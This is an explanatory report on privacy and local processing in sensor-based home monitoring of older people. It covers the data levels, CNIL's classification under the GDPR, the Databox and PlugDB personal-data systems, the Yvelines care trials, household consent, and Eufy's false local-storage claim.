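# Keeping sensor data inside the home: privacy and local processing in AI monitoring of older people

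## What home monitoring records and what leaves the house

Home monitoring of older people uses sensors and software in a private home to let someone elsewhere know how the person living there is getting on. It is part of a wider field that researchers call ambient assisted living, which covers technology that forms part of a home and helps an older or disabled person live there safely. In this report, "resident" means the person being monitored, and "recipient" means anyone who sees what the system sends out, such as a son or daughter, a care agency, a clinician, a company or a public body.

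Schoenfeld, Trimboli and colleagues (2025) report in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* that more than three quarters of older Americans want to stay in their own homes as long as they can, while the workforce that would look after them is shrinking. By their figures, 60% of older people in the United States know about in-home sensors, but fewer than 5% have them. Privacy is one obstacle. A system must monitor the bathroom at all hours to detect falls there, and people reasonably ask where the recordings go.

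Local processing is one way to protect privacy. The sensor itself, or a computer inside the home, analyses the data and sends out only a dashboard, a short report or an alarm. How well this works depends on what the sensors pick up and what the outgoing messages contain.

### The sensors and what software infers from them

Most everyday monitoring relies on motion and door sensors. A passive infrared sensor registers the change in heat radiation when a warm body crosses its field of view, and a contact sensor registers a door, drawer or cupboard opening. *A Personalised Formal Verification Framework for Monitoring Activities of Daily Living* (2025) describes homes with between 15 and 24 such sensors, including one that covered the kitchen shelf where a participant kept medication. According to *An Interdisciplinary Overview on Ambient Assisted Living Systems for Health Monitoring* (Zieni,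 Ritchie and colleagues, 2025), software can use the pattern of signals to work out which room the resident is in, how long they stay and how fast they walk. After a few weeks, the software can compare each new day with the resident's usual routine.

Bed sensors measure pressure or vibration. The simplest show only whether someone is in the bed. More sensitive ones detect the body's recoil at each heartbeat, and software calculates heart rate and breathing rate from this movement. Kumar, Qaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Non‐imaging Passive Infrared Matrix Bed Occupancy Sensor for Persons with Dementia*, instead mounted a small grid of infrared detectors on the ceiling. The grid distinguishes an occupied bed from an empty one despite heavy blankets and odd sleeping positions.

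Smart plugs and meters measure electricity use. A household's load curve (its power use over time) shows when people get up and go to bed, when they are away and how many of them live there, as the French data protection regulator, CNIL, noted in its *Compliance Package on Smart Meters* (2014). A single meter reliably identifies only large appliances such as ovens and washing machines. Measuring at several points, as a set of smart plugs does, gives more detail.

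Radar units send out radio waves and measure what comes back. Breathing and heartbeat each shift the returning waves slightly, so a unit on the wall can estimate both rates without touching anyone. Oliveira, Simões and colleagues (2026) report in their review of such devices, *Unobtrusive Sensing at Home Towards Healthcare 5.0*, that some designs work through walls. Ordinary colour cameras give software the most information. It can detect falls and posture, and estimate pulse and blood pressure from tiny colour changes in the skin. Thermal cameras record heat instead of visible light and can be very coarse. The Chilean trial in *Improvement in Quality of Life with Use of Ambient-Assisted Living* used a thermal sensor of only 32 by 24 pixels. This was enough to infer that a resident was watching television, based on presence in the living room and little change from pixel to pixel.

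Microphones can detect a fall, breaking glass or a voice command, but they can also pick up conversations. Some designs keep no sound after analysis. Wearables such as watches and wristbands measure steps, pulse, sleep and blood oxygen. They record mainly the person who chose to wear them, but the manufacturer typically stores the results.

Zieni and colleagues rate cameras low on privacy and thermal sensors high, because a heat signature shows no face, though they acknowledge that the ratings are their own interpretation. Hiding the face is an odd criterion for a home, because if a woman lives alone, data from her bathroom sensor can be linked to her without it. Sensors without a lens can also identify people. Oliveira and colleagues describe a cushion that recognises the sitter by heartbeat pattern, floor tiles that can give information about who is walking on them, and a combination of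 radar and depth camera that separates the vital signs of two people who share a home. That last ability matters to visitors, partners and care workers, whom the sensors also record and who may never have agreed to be monitored.

### Five levels of data

The data change form several times between the sensor and the recipient. For example, a woman who lives alone might get out of bed at 02:11 and go to the bathroom.

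| Level | What it is | The bathroom visit |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Measurements as the sensor produces them | Pressure readings from the bed mat, heat changes in the hall, vibrations in the floor |
| Event | A single interpreted fact drawn from raw data | "Bathroom door opened at 02:14" |
| Recognised activity | Something a person does, which software infers from events or from a stretch of signal | "Used the toilet, 02:14 to 02:21" |
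| Summary | A description of a day or a trend, as text, chart or dashboard | "Up four times last night; usually once" |
| Alert | A message that goes out because software flagged something for attention | "Possible urinary infection, please check" |

Interpretation of the data begins at the sensor. The motion sensors in *A Personalised Formal Verification Framework for Monitoring Activities of Daily Living* have two states, clear and detected. Movement switches the sensor to detected for 30 seconds, and any further movement restarts the timer. Seven minutes of washing and moving around may therefore be recorded as one "detected" and one "clear", with no detail about how the person moved.

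A stranger who obtained the raw readings from an older woman's bed mat would learn almost nothing without software to interpret them. Raw camera frames, however, show her in her nightdress and are more intimate than anything derived from them. An event record, such as a door opening, gives a time and a place but doesn't establish that she opened the door. An activity record tells the recipient what she did in the room. A summary adds a comparison with other nights, which shows the recipient a habit and a change in it that she may well not have noticed herself. Some summaries are for relatives who live far away, and *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026) deals with versions that a language model writes for them.

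The alert is the shortest item and contains a medical suspicion. Such an alert is realistic. In *Digital remote monitoring for screening and early detection of urinary tract infections*, researchers used cheap home devices to follow 117 people with dementia over 27,828 person-days and trained a model to estimate the risk of infection. Statistics on bathroom visits were among the strongest contributors to the estimate. The Chilean team treated frequent night-time urination as a possible sign of diabetes or kidney trouble and reported it to clinicians.

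The alert may also be wrong. After researchers in the infection study sorted the scores into risk groups, the model caught 74.7% of infections (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 87.9% of cases without one, so it wrongly flagged about one in eight of the cases without an infection. False alarms take up the recipient's time. They also intrude on the resident's privacy, since somebody has now heard about an illness she does not have.

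Sending less data does not necessarily mean disclosing less, as shown by a vibration-sensing system that Lee, Weakley and colleagues (2026) installed and describe in *Home Health System Deployment Experience for Geriatric Care Remote Monitoring*. Each home has four or five geophones, metal cylinders that pick up vibrations in whatever surface they touch. Each geophone takes about 6,800 samples a second and produces around 16 GB a day. The researchers wanted to recognise ordinary domestic acts. In a test flat where healthy young volunteers followed set routines, the signals for putting down an object, turning on the shower, walking and refilling a medicine bottle fell into distinct groups.

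A worried son might like such a system to send him the message "No medicine taken since Tuesday". It is 31 characters long, roughly one five-hundred-millionth of the 16 GB that one device records in a day. He could do nothing with the 16 GB, but from the message he would learn that his mother is skipping her pills, which she may have decided not to mention.

Raw data still carries privacy risks. Geophones fixed to a bed frame can measure heart rate and breathing, as Oliveira and colleagues note, so anyone with better software might later extract quite different information from an archive collected to count footsteps. Keeping raw data at home protects residents from this open-ended reuse, but it doesn't make the outgoing message any less revealing.

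### Local processing, the gateway and the cloud

In most homes with several sensors, the signals first go by short-range radio to a home gateway, a small computer that collects them. In *A Personalised Formal Verification Framework for Monitoring Activities of Daily Living*, a radio receiver passes the signals to home-automation software, which stores them in a database. The designer can then have the gateway analyse the data or forward it to the cloud, meaning computers outside the home that a company, university or health service runs. Zieni and colleagues report that many off-the-shelf products use the cloud because central servers are easier to manage and scale up.

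Besides protecting privacy, local processing responds faster and keeps working when the internet connection fails, which matters for detecting falls. But a small computer has limited storage and computing power, and it cannot easily compare one resident with thousands of others. Because it sits in the home, somebody can also tamper with it or steal it.

Some designs fall in between. A group at Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan plans to process floor-pressure and motion data in the room and send out only model parameters, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. In this method, called federated learning, a central server would combine the parameters from many rooms into a better shared model. As of *Toward Dignity-Aware AI* (2025), the test room existed but had not yet supplied any of the published results. Personal data management systems instead store a person's data under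 that person's control and let others run approved analyses on it.

Data stored locally can still leave the home. Lee and colleagues kept their geophone recordings off the internet, and the link to the cloud carried only technical status, such as free disk space and whether the sensors were working. The system saved the recordings to a drive in the home, and the researchers collected them once a week. Keeping the recordings offline was a sensible precaution against hackers, and the participants were part of an approved study. But the last home produced 70 GB a day, so the researchers carried close to half a terabyte of raw data out of it each week.

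### What counts as leaving, in European law

CNIL worked out a useful classification for exactly this problem. It first drew the distinction for household energy data, in CNIL's *Innovative home energy management*, and then adapted it to technology for older people in CNIL's *Silver économie et données personnelles* (2017), guidance that it prepared with the French electrical and electronics industry. There are three scenarios:

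- IN → IN: the data stay in the home, under the resident's sole control and for personal use.
- IN → OUT: the data go to outsiders such as a service provider, a doctor or an emergency call centre.
- IN → OUT → IN: the data go to outsiders and trigger an automatic action on equipment back in the home.

Monitoring of the woman who got up at 02:11 could fall under any of the three categories. CNIL's example of IN → IN is a system that detects people getting up at night and lights their way, and which may record how often they get up. Its example of IN → OUT is a pad under the mattress that alerts the emergency services if the person stays out of bed too long. If a company's server received the bed signal and switched on the hall light remotely, that would be IN → OUT → IN.

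Data can travel over the public network to a relative's phone and still count as IN → IN, provided no central server stores them and only relatives or legal representatives receive them. CNIL bases the category on who receives the data, and it counts the family as inside. IN → IN therefore offers no protection to a resident whose main worry is her children seeing the data.

The classification matters under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018. The GDPR puts most duties on the data controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data. A data processor handles data on the controller's behalf. In CNIL's example, a care home offers its residents fall alerts and hires a company to supply the equipment. The home is the controller and the company is the processor. If a private customer buys the same service directly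 and the company uses the data for its own purposes, the company becomes the controller.

The household exemption covers private individuals who use such devices at home for purely personal ends, and relatives who help them without being paid carers. CNIL limits it to systems that run on the resident's initiative and under the resident's full control, alone or with a relative's help. That condition is hard to reconcile with a son installing sensors over his mother's objections.

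Suppliers often promise to pseudonymise data, which means replacing the name with a code that someone can still link back to the person. Such data remain personal data under the GDPR; only irreversible anonymisation takes them outside it. Suppliers also often promise that residents can take their data to another provider. That right covers the readings that a device generates, such as the log of a connected pillbox, but not the profile that a company infers from them. It is therefore strongest for raw data, which residents are least able to understand.

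### Confidentiality and control

Older people object to monitoring for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Fasoli, De Luca and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and Vulnerabilities in Older Adults Without Cognitive Impairments*, reviewed 70 interview and focus-group studies on sensors, health apps and care robots. Confidentiality, or who gets the data, came up in 24 studies, and participants in all 24 saw the technology as a threat to it. Control and surveillance came up in 19, of which 16 were mostly negative. Stigma or infantilisation came up in 13, with participants seeing the devices as a sign of dependency or feeling that the designers were treating them like children.

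Some participants worried about confidentiality. One imagined a burglar seeing the data and coming to her home after she had gone out, and others feared relatives "knowing too much" and using it against them. Participants also complained about control. One said, "You'd feel like a puppet on a string," and another thought of East Germany, where everyone watched everyone else. These two objected to being watched and judged at all, even by people entitled to look.

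Local processing directly improves confidentiality by reducing the number of people and companies that hold the data. It does not change how much control the resident has over being monitored. The sensor is still on the wall, and a daughter may still call to ask why her mother was up at two in the morning. Local processing might indirectly make the resident more comfortable if she believes that nobody sees the pictures, but that comfort is justified only if the belief is true.

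These counts are of studies, so they don't measure how many older people feel this way. Fasoli and colleagues searched the literature in March 2022, before language models began writing summaries of people's days, and they excluded people with cognitive impairment, who are a large part of the market. The findings were not all negative. In 33 of the 36 studies that touched on physical frailty, participants thought the technology helped, often because somebody would know if they fell.

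### Four questions

A supplier's description of a system often covers only some of four points: what the system senses, what leaves the home, who receives it, and who can check or stop it. For example, "no cameras" is only about sensing, and "raw data never leave the home" covers only one of the five levels.

Even a single resident may not always want the same people to receive their data. Of the 112 Americans aged 50 and over whom Schoenfeld and colleagues surveyed, about four in five were willing to share sensor data regularly with family and with healthcare providers. They were more comfortable including professional carers and monitoring companies when they imagined being ill, so permission given during an illness may not hold after recovery. Clinicians may also ask for fine detail where residents want firm limits, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Navigating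 human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*.

People without technical training will find it hard to check what leaves the house. Lee and colleagues' gateway sent its status reports through an encrypted tunnel, which is good security, but a family looking at the router could see that data was leaving the house but not what it contained. CNIL recommends that residents be able to switch off any function at any time and erase what the device has stored. However, many residents depend on someone else to set up and manage the equipment, as Saka and Das (2026) stress in *SoK*, their review of 44 studies. That person often receives the data too.

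The first private home in the geophone project belonged to an 84-year-old woman with dementia. The researchers left sticky notes beside the sensors asking her not to unplug them. She unplugged them all, and when interviewed afterwards she could not remember doing it. Nobody can say whether she was refusing the monitoring, or whether she had the capacity to refuse it. Lee and colleagues classify this as tampering and conclude that the sensors should be harder to notice. But unplugging a sensor is also the simplest way for a resident to stop it recording, which she can't do if she can't find it.

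## Databox and PlugDB: personal data systems that run in the home

Unplugging a sensor is a crude way to control it, because this disables everything the sensor does, including the fall alarm. A personal data management system ought to give residents finer choices, such as letting the bathroom sensor switch on the light but keeping its readings from the care agency.

Databox and PlugDB both came from publicly funded research. Databox, from the universities of Nottingham and Cambridge and Imperial College London, is a small computer in the home that runs other people's software on the resident's data. PlugDB, from the French computer science institute Inria, keeps a person's records on a secure chip and answers queries about them. Neither was originally meant for monitoring older people with sensors, but both are useful here because the researchers published how the parts work and, for Databox,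 many doubts about them.

### How sensor data enter a Databox

Haddadi, Howard and colleagues proposed Databox in *Personal Data* (2015) as an alternative to online companies gathering personal data on their own servers. The project began in October 2016. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Towards trusted data sharing*, it had a £1.2 million public grant, and the companies involved included the BBC, BT and Microsoft.

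A hypothetical example shows how Databox would work in an older person's home. A woman in her eighties lives alone, with motion sensors in the hall, bedroom and bathroom, and her daughter wants to know if she fails to get up one morning. A developer writes an inactivity app that reads the motion data and may send out one alert a day. Crabtree, Lodge and colleagues, in *Building Accountability into the Internet of Things*, describe nearly every part this app would need.

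The signals first reach a driver, software that handles one type of device. The driver writes each source's readings to a separate data store. Whoever sets up the box uses a dashboard to label the sensors (for example, "bathroom") and record whose they are. Each store runs in a container, an isolated package of software that can reach only what the box permits. An intruder who breaks into one store therefore doesn't automatically get the rest.

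Some devices connect to the box directly. Others send their readings to the manufacturer's servers, and the box then fetches a copy over the internet. Databox accepts both, but the second kind is much less private. If the woman also had a bed sensor of that kind, her raw data would leave the house before reaching Databox, and the manufacturer would still have it.

### What the app declares and what the resident agrees to

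*Enabling Trusted App Development @ The Edge* (Lodge, Brown and Crabtree, 2018) describes the visual editor in which developers build Databox apps by joining blocks together. The inactivity app would have three source blocks for the motion sensors, a processing block that works out the time since the last movement, and an output block that exports the alert. The box will install an app only if it has a manifest, which states what data the app reads, at what level of detail, and what it does with the results. The editor can fill in much of the manifest automatically because it has a record of every block. The developer adds a plain description of the app's purpose and the information that the GDPR requires, such as who will receive the data.

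The resident also sees a risk rating, which rises if an app exports data or uses unverified code or uncertified hardware. Lodge and colleagues call the rating "by no means infallible". It depends on how the developer assembled and configured the blocks, so it ignores the relationship between the resident and the recipient. For example, an alert telling a daughter that her mother spent the morning in bed is riskier if the daughter is already arguing for a care home, but no block in the editor represents that.

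The manifest is also the consent form, where the resident can choose which sensors the app may use and, if the sensor allows it, how often the app gets a reading. A developer can also let the resident choose a reporting frequency, from continuous to monthly. Suppose the woman excludes the bathroom sensor and limits the other two to one reading every half hour, either "moved" or "did not move". The app can still detect that nobody has moved since last night, but it can no longer count how many times she got up.

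Because she left out the bathroom, the app cannot distinguish a long bath from a collapse, so her daughter will get some false alarms. The half-hour interval also delays alerts, which matters much more for a fall than for a missed breakfast. The Royal Academy of Engineering describes an interface, then under development, that would help people with such decisions by showing what an app can and cannot infer at each level of detail. It is hard to build because what can be inferred depends partly on what the recipient already knows.

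### Running the app, sending the alert and keeping a log

Once the resident accepts, the box enforces her choices. The app runs in its own container. A component called the arbiter issues the inactivity app access tokens, which work as digital passes, for the hall and bedroom stores only. If the developer has hidden an instruction to read the bathroom store in the app, that instruction fails.

The container has no connection to the network, so the app cannot send anything out by itself. The app writes its result to an export module, a separate secured container whose output the box can monitor. The team was also exploring whether Databox could act as a firewall, with a list of approved destinations. In the example, the export module would pass one message a day to the daughter's phone and block anything else.

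At 10:00 one morning, the app finds no movement in either room since 22:40 the night before. It writes "No movement this morning" to the export module, which sends the message to the daughter, and she rings her mother.

Every data store keeps an audit log of queries, outside transfers and commands to devices. For that Tuesday, the logs would show the app's queries to the hall and bedroom stores and one outgoing message. Apps built in the visual editor also come with an inspection screen, where the user can trace an output back through the blocks to the original readings. The mother could use it to find out why her daughter had rung, but the more likely user is whoever manages the box for her, who may well be the daughter.

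Databox can also show people a result before it goes out. The working party of European data protection regulators had recommended this kind of review. It suits a monthly report but would defeat the purpose of an inactivity alert, because a woman lying on the floor, unable to move, cannot approve the message. A designer could have the box announce the alert and give her five minutes to cancel it, but if she didn't respond, the message would go out without her approval.

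### What the design prevents

The developer never receives the motion data, so it cannot build an archive of them. If the company later decides to sell reports on people's sleep, or someone breaks into its servers, only the alerts will be available. The app also cannot read sensors that the resident has refused to share.

Withdrawing consent is also simpler. Haddadi and colleagues point out that an owner can easily revoke access when software runs where the data is stored and sends no copy elsewhere. When a company has a copy, the owner depends on the company to delete it. A Databox resident can end the processing by uninstalling the app, although alerts already sent can't be recalled.

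The box's code was open, so outside experts could check that local processing really was local. Customers of the camera brand Eufy had no way to do this, and the company's claim of local storage proved false. Third-party developers could keep the code for their Databox apps closed, but the team planned to vet every app before release, a process that the Royal Academy of Engineering calls intensive.

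Some parts of the Databox were outside the home by design. *Personal data management with the Databox* (Mortier, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a collection of physical and cloud-hosted components, including an app store in the cloud. The store's operator could learn that a household had downloaded an inactivity monitor, which suggests that a frail person lives there.

### What an approved app can still reveal

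Databox would not block an alert that the resident has approved. But if she sometimes stays in bed because she is low, she may want to keep "No movement this morning" to herself. When no alert comes, her daughter knows that she was up by ten. The app therefore discloses one yes-or-no fact every day, and after a year the daughter can count the bad mornings and see whether they are becoming more common.

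That calculation applies only if the wording of the alert is fixed. If the developer can write free text, a limit of one message a day restricts very little. A standard text message holds 160 characters of seven bits each, or 1,120 bits. A record of whether the woman was in her bedroom, taken every two minutes for a day, needs 720 bits. A dishonest developer whose app had access to such frequent readings could fit the whole record into the one permitted message. Somebody monitoring the export module would notice gibberish, but might not notice a code that used ordinary words. A short list of approved sentences would be a much stronger limit than a daily quota.

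Haddadi and colleagues also worried that repeated queries could together reveal what each query alone would hide. Suppose an app is allowed to export only the average number of bathroom visits per night. It reports an average of 1.93 over the first 29 nights, or 56 visits, and then 2.0 over 30 nights, or 60 visits. By subtracting the totals, the recipient learns that the resident got up four times on the last night, which is the kind of detail the averages-only rule was meant to hide.

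One remedy is differential privacy, which adds a carefully chosen amount of random error to each answer to hide any single record. Haddadi and colleagues list it as something a Databox might support. It works best for statistics about large groups. When an app monitors one person, the recipient often needs to know last night's unusual figure, and random error that hid it would make the app useless.

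Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge that a developer with more than one app on the box could likewise combine the results into a rich profile. They suggest another app that would monitor the exports and warn the user about what someone could infer from them. But as the 2015 proposal had already noted, the box would need all the information the recipient has, which is a lot if the recipient is a care agency that sends someone round every morning.

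Lastly, Databox brings together data that used to be scattered. The European regulators had advised deleting raw data as soon as the software has extracted what it needs, but Databox keeps it in its stores for later apps to use unless the user clears the store. This makes the box attractive to a burglar, or to a relative with the password. The team did not want to create such a "honey pot" and was still discussing whether the box should archive data at all when the Royal Academy of Engineering wrote about the project.

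### What became of Databox

The researchers tested the app-building tools with the public and industry rather than in homes. Lodge and colleagues estimate that more than 3,000 people came across the tools at hackathons, a Mozilla festival and a BT trade showcase. At the festival, visitors made chocolate pots by following instructions that responded to data from connected kitchen utensils. Developers mostly understood the blocks, but one remarked that "coming up with an idea of what to build is half the trouble". Industry visitors readily thought of uses in insurance, medical trials and managed housing. These events do not show whether a frail person could run a Databox or whether a relative could rely on its alerts.

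Crabtree and colleagues acknowledged that the model was "largely symbolic" at the time, though working code existed. Researchers also planned to use Databox in dementia care. A second round of public funding ended on 31 May 2020, according to the *Databox* project page of Horizon Digital Economy Research, a Nottingham research institute. That page lists no later release, and the consortium had no fixed plans for a commercial product. It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the software. Databox is now best treated as a well-documented design that someone could revive, and a family cannot count on it as a product.

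Other personal data systems also struggled. Crabtree and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum count of more than one new personal data management service a week between January 2013 and January 2014. Few people adopted them, partly because they were afraid to store personal data in the cloud. Keeping the data on a box in the home addresses that fear, but someone has to maintain the box.

### PlugDB's secure chip

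PlugDB started from a different problem, which is that older people who need a lot of care have a doctor, nurses, a physiotherapist and social workers who all need parts of the same record. Inria's *How does it work?* describes a portable personal server built around a secure chip like the one in a bank card, but with much more storage. The chip holds a database of the person's records, or links to encrypted files elsewhere.

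Access depends on rules. Some are ready-made for professional roles, so a nurse and a physiotherapist see different views of the same record, and the owner can add more. A nurse first proves her identity, for example with a fingerprint. Software inside the chip then computes the answer from the part of the record her role allows and releases only that answer. A rule can permit a calculation, such as an average, without showing the figures behind it, though the subtraction described above would work here too.

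PlugDB differs from Databox mainly in how it enforces access rules. Databox runs on an ordinary small computer and relies on software to keep its containers apart. An expert who has physical access to the machine, or controls its operating system, might get round that software. PlugDB protects both the data and the access rules with hardware that resists physical tampering. Inria's *DMSP solution*, which describes the care record built on PlugDB, argues that an attack would bring little gain for the effort, because the attacker must first obtain the device and then break a smart card to get one person's data. A successful attack on a central server could yield thousands of records.

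This argument is convincing for thieves and hackers, but it doesn't cover a social worker who reads what her role permits and repeats it to the family. The owner can't open the tamper-resistant chip either, so she has to trust the people who made and programmed it.

A chip can also get lost or break, so the system keeps an encrypted archive on an outside server, and only the owner has access to the key. The data therefore leave the home, but the server's operator cannot read them. For a person with dementia, this arrangement protects privacy but also means that nobody else can use the key on their behalf.

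### The Yvelines trial

Yvelines, a French department west of Paris, agreed to test the idea with Inria. A paper by Anciaux, Berthelot and colleagues, in *Dossiers Personnels Ubiquitaires et Sécurisés*, lists the participants in the early work as Inria, the department's council, the smart-card manufacturer Gemalto and the company Santeos. Inria gives three practical reasons for avoiding a central server: professionals would have needed an internet connection at every bedside, hosting so much sensitive information securely would have been expensive, and both patients and professionals distrusted putting it all in one place.

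Inria's *Experimentation* reports that the 18-month trial involved 40 patients, 20 social workers and 60 volunteer doctors and nurses. The ratio of two professionals to each patient gives some idea of how many recipients a care record can have. Patients and professionals had mini-PCs, and the same screens gave access to either a central server or the patient's own device. The patient's device could exchange updates with the server without its own connection, using a method from networks that hold messages until something can carry them onward.

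The devices held medical, social and administrative records, plus the information professionals needed to coordinate their work, but no sensor streams. A nurse's note is short and contains only what someone has chosen to record. The Yvelines trial did not test whether a secure chip could store or analyse the far larger output of sensors such as Lee and colleagues' geophones. Such a chip would be better suited to events and summaries from another computer in the home, which would then need its own protection.

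The numbers also don't show whether the trial succeeded, and Inria's undated account ends with an audit of the results still under way. The changes that followed suggest some of what had been awkward. Inria's *Solution improvement* lists a switch to standard components that any electronics company could make, a Bluetooth connection, and fingerprint login so that patients would no longer have to remember a PIN. The designers also added a sort of secure answering machine, with a microphone that lets anyone leave a spoken message for a professional in the patient's file without needing a computer. The feature is sensible, but it also put a microphone in the home of a vulnerable person, whose visitors would have to trust that it recorded only when someone meant it to.

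### DomYcile, a box that records visits

The department of Yvelines has been installing a different box, called DomYcile, in people's homes since 2017. *DomYcile* (2022), a decision by the Conseil départemental des Yvelines, sets out its purposes. The box makes home-help visits traceable and speeds up billing. It is also meant to reduce paperwork and support a digital notebook that everyone who works in the home can share with the resident's close relatives.

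The council credits a joint laboratory linked to PlugDB with helping to build and improve the system. The laboratory's partners are the company Hippocad and PETRUS, a research team at the University of Versailles Saint-Quentin (UVSQ). The university describes PlugDB as the core of the team's software. The council's decision does not mention PlugDB, so it is unclear how much of the chip's privacy design is in the boxes in people's homes.

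The earlier care record was meant to give patients real control over their files and strong privacy guarantees, but the council lists neither among DomYcile's purposes. The box records when each visit takes place, and these times leave the home for billing, so in CNIL's terms the data go from IN to OUT.

DomYcile monitors the care worker more closely than anyone else. In other systems, motion sensors detect care workers only incidentally, but the DomYcile box exists to record their hours. This can help the resident, who should not pay for an hour when the helper stayed forty minutes. It also creates a record of how much help she gets and when, and anyone who sees the bills will see that help increase as she becomes frailer.

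The Département des Yvelines' *Guide Seniors* (2025) says that everyone who receives the APA, the French allowance for people who need help with daily life, gets a DomYcile box at home. With Databox, residents would instead choose which apps to install from an app store.

DomYcile was therefore still in use in September 2025. The council had approved a partnership with Hippocad, the university and the postal company La Poste for 2022 to 2025, partly to remove obstacles to the system's use and prepare it for other areas. The Département des Yvelines' call for home-care providers for 2024 to 2028, *Dossier de candidatures*, has a section of rules on using DomYcile.

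PlugDB continued as a research platform. PETRUS's programme includes trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that keep code and data separate from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Many can also produce a signed statement of which program they are running, which an outsider can check without seeing any personal data. This would be an advance for home monitoring, because a family could verify that the box runs the approved software. They would still have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and they would need someone competent to tell them what the approved software does.

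### Household data belong to several people

Databox and PlugDB both assume an owner who decides about her own data. Researchers at the University of Nottingham tested this assumption between September and December 2018. Databox was not yet ready for homes, so they used two cardboard boxes instead, a red one for keeping data private and a blue one for letting others have access. They asked 38 participants in 22 British households to sort cards that each named a type of data, such as shopping, location or voice recordings. They were most interested in how people explained their choices.

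Three quarters of the participants could see a place for something like Databox in their lives. Many of the rest disliked the idea of keeping all their data in one place. On balance, participants were willing to give family and friends access to 18 of the 24 types of data. They most wanted to keep private their messages, finances, biometric data and data from a "smart bathroom". People who live together already share tablets, accounts and bills, and they know a good deal about each other without any technology.

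Participants often wanted privacy so that they would not have to explain to partners or relatives what they watched, how they cleaned or what they did in the bathroom. The level of detail also mattered, since letting a partner see that £100 had been spent was different from letting them see that it had gone on sweets. The researchers concluded that people decide what to share case by case, according to who is asking and why, and that no one person has an obvious right to decide about data that several people have produced.

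This is awkward when monitoring older people. A motion sensor in the hall doesn't distinguish between the resident, her husband and the woman who comes to help her wash. If the resident approves an app, she approves it for all of them. And fall detection needs data from the bathroom, which participants particularly wanted to keep private.

The study has limits as evidence about older people, since 87% of participants were between 20 and 59 and the researchers recruited them through their own social networks. Families played the game together, so a teenager or a wife might have held back. Some participants misunderstood the cards and answered questions about relatives by talking about companies. Still, the wish to avoid explaining oneself probably doesn't fade with age, and a resident has more to explain than most people if her daughter gets a message about her mornings.

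Crabtree and colleagues anticipated part of the problem when they designed Databox. They gave each member of the household an account and allowed people to share devices, data and apps. The box could, for example, require everyone's consent before anyone deleted shared data. The designers considered this joint management a unique feature. The Nottingham study gives reason to doubt that it would help much, because busy families are unlikely to write rules in advance for situations they normally settle by talking. Accounts would be even less useful for a care worker who is in the house for forty minutes.

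A simpler measure might work better for visitors. European regulators recommended a "do not collect" option that quickly stops a device from recording, and a switch by the front door could do this for the whole house during a visit. The switch would also suspend fall detection. This is tolerable while a care worker is in the room, but if she forgets to turn the system back on, the resident is left without fall detection after she leaves.

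### Consent and unequal power

Janssen, Cobbe and Singh (2020) make a broader objection in *Personal information management systems*, published in *Internet Policy Review*. Systems like Databox give people information and choices, on the theory that they will then be able to protect themselves. The three researchers think this theory is mistaken because companies' advantage over their users is structural, and they write that "decentralising processing does not necessarily imply decentralising power".

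Part of the case is that a manifest lists the data an app requests, but usually not the reason it needs them rather than something less sensitive. Once a result has left the box, the resident can see at most who received it first. The organisation that runs the system can't easily police developers either, because it can't see what happens on people's devices, and giving it access would create a back door. A developer whose app runs in thousands of homes can compare the results and learn things that no single user could.

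The authors also object to making individuals responsible for risks they cannot control. A user needs some technical and legal knowledge to judge an app, and if she judges badly, she appears to be at fault. Worse, some promoters of these systems advertise them to companies as a way to reduce people's resistance to sharing data. A reassuring dashboard could then lead people to disclose more than they would have without it.

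Janssen and colleagues were writing mainly about businesses that make money by profiling their customers, not about worried family members. But home care also has an imbalance of power, because the data may go to the person who does the resident's shopping or the agency that provides the care visits. A resident who depends on them is in a poor position to negotiate sampling rates.

Janssen and colleagues explain that, under European law, developers will generally need the user's consent to process any data on a personal data management system that is a physical device in the home, as Databox is. For cloud systems, other legal grounds may be available. The resident's consent therefore carries more legal weight when the system is in the home, but other people may find that consent easiest to obtain when the resident is old.

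The authors mention a partial answer, which is ready-made settings from civil society groups or other trusted bodies that users could adopt without studying every option. A charity for older people might publish settings for inactivity apps, with fixed wording, one alert a day and no bathroom data. A resident would find it easier to tell her family that she uses the charity's settings than to defend her own. Contracts can also help. Mydex, a company that runs a personal data service, forbids developers to pass users' data to third parties unless their notice to users expressly permits it.

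Databox's defenders could also reply that it can do some good without equalising power. A company cannot misuse an archive that it doesn't have, however strong its position. This seems right for raw sensor data, even if the resident never opens the dashboard. But Databox doesn't improve the terms on which she gets care. The box will block an app she refuses, but if the agency makes the app a condition of its visits, she will probably install it.

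## Eufy: a claim of local storage that proved false

Databox's code was open, so an expert could check where the data went. Most cameras and speakers that families buy in shops are closed products, so buyers have to take the manufacturer's word that recordings stay at home. Eufy, a brand of the Chinese electronics company Anker Innovations, built its marketing on that promise. Mozilla Foundation's *eufy Indoor Cam S350 Privacy Review* recounts how the promise turned out to be untrue.

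Eufy sells its cameras to ordinary households, not as care equipment, but monitoring systems for older people often have much the same parts: a sensor, somewhere to store its data, a company server and an app on a relative's phone. Their makers often make the same promise about raw data. The stakes are higher in care, because the sensor may be in a bedroom instead of beside the front door, and the person it records may not have the app.

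### What Paul Moore found

Eufy's Video Doorbell Dual has two cameras, two-way audio and a radar that detects movement. According to Biometric Update, a trade news site, Eufy advertised it as independent of the cloud and promised that "no one has access to your data but you." On 21 November 2022 Paul Moore, an information security consultant who was testing one, asked the company on Twitter why his "local storage" doorbell was storing every face on Eufy's servers without encryption. *Eufy responds to allegations of insecure cameras, violation of privacy laws* (Showers, 2022) reports that he also asked why he could stream from his camera without authentication.

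Although Moore had not turned on cloud storage, his doorbell sent thumbnails (small still images from the video) to Eufy's servers at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Even after he deleted the recordings from his own system, he could still open the thumbnails online, according to Tom's Guide's *Eufy cameras allegedly uploaded data to the cloud*. He then tried another camera with a separate storage box and a different username, and Eufy's system still linked his picture to his facial recognition ID. Tom's Guide concluded that this should be possible only if Eufy kept facial recognition data in the cloud.

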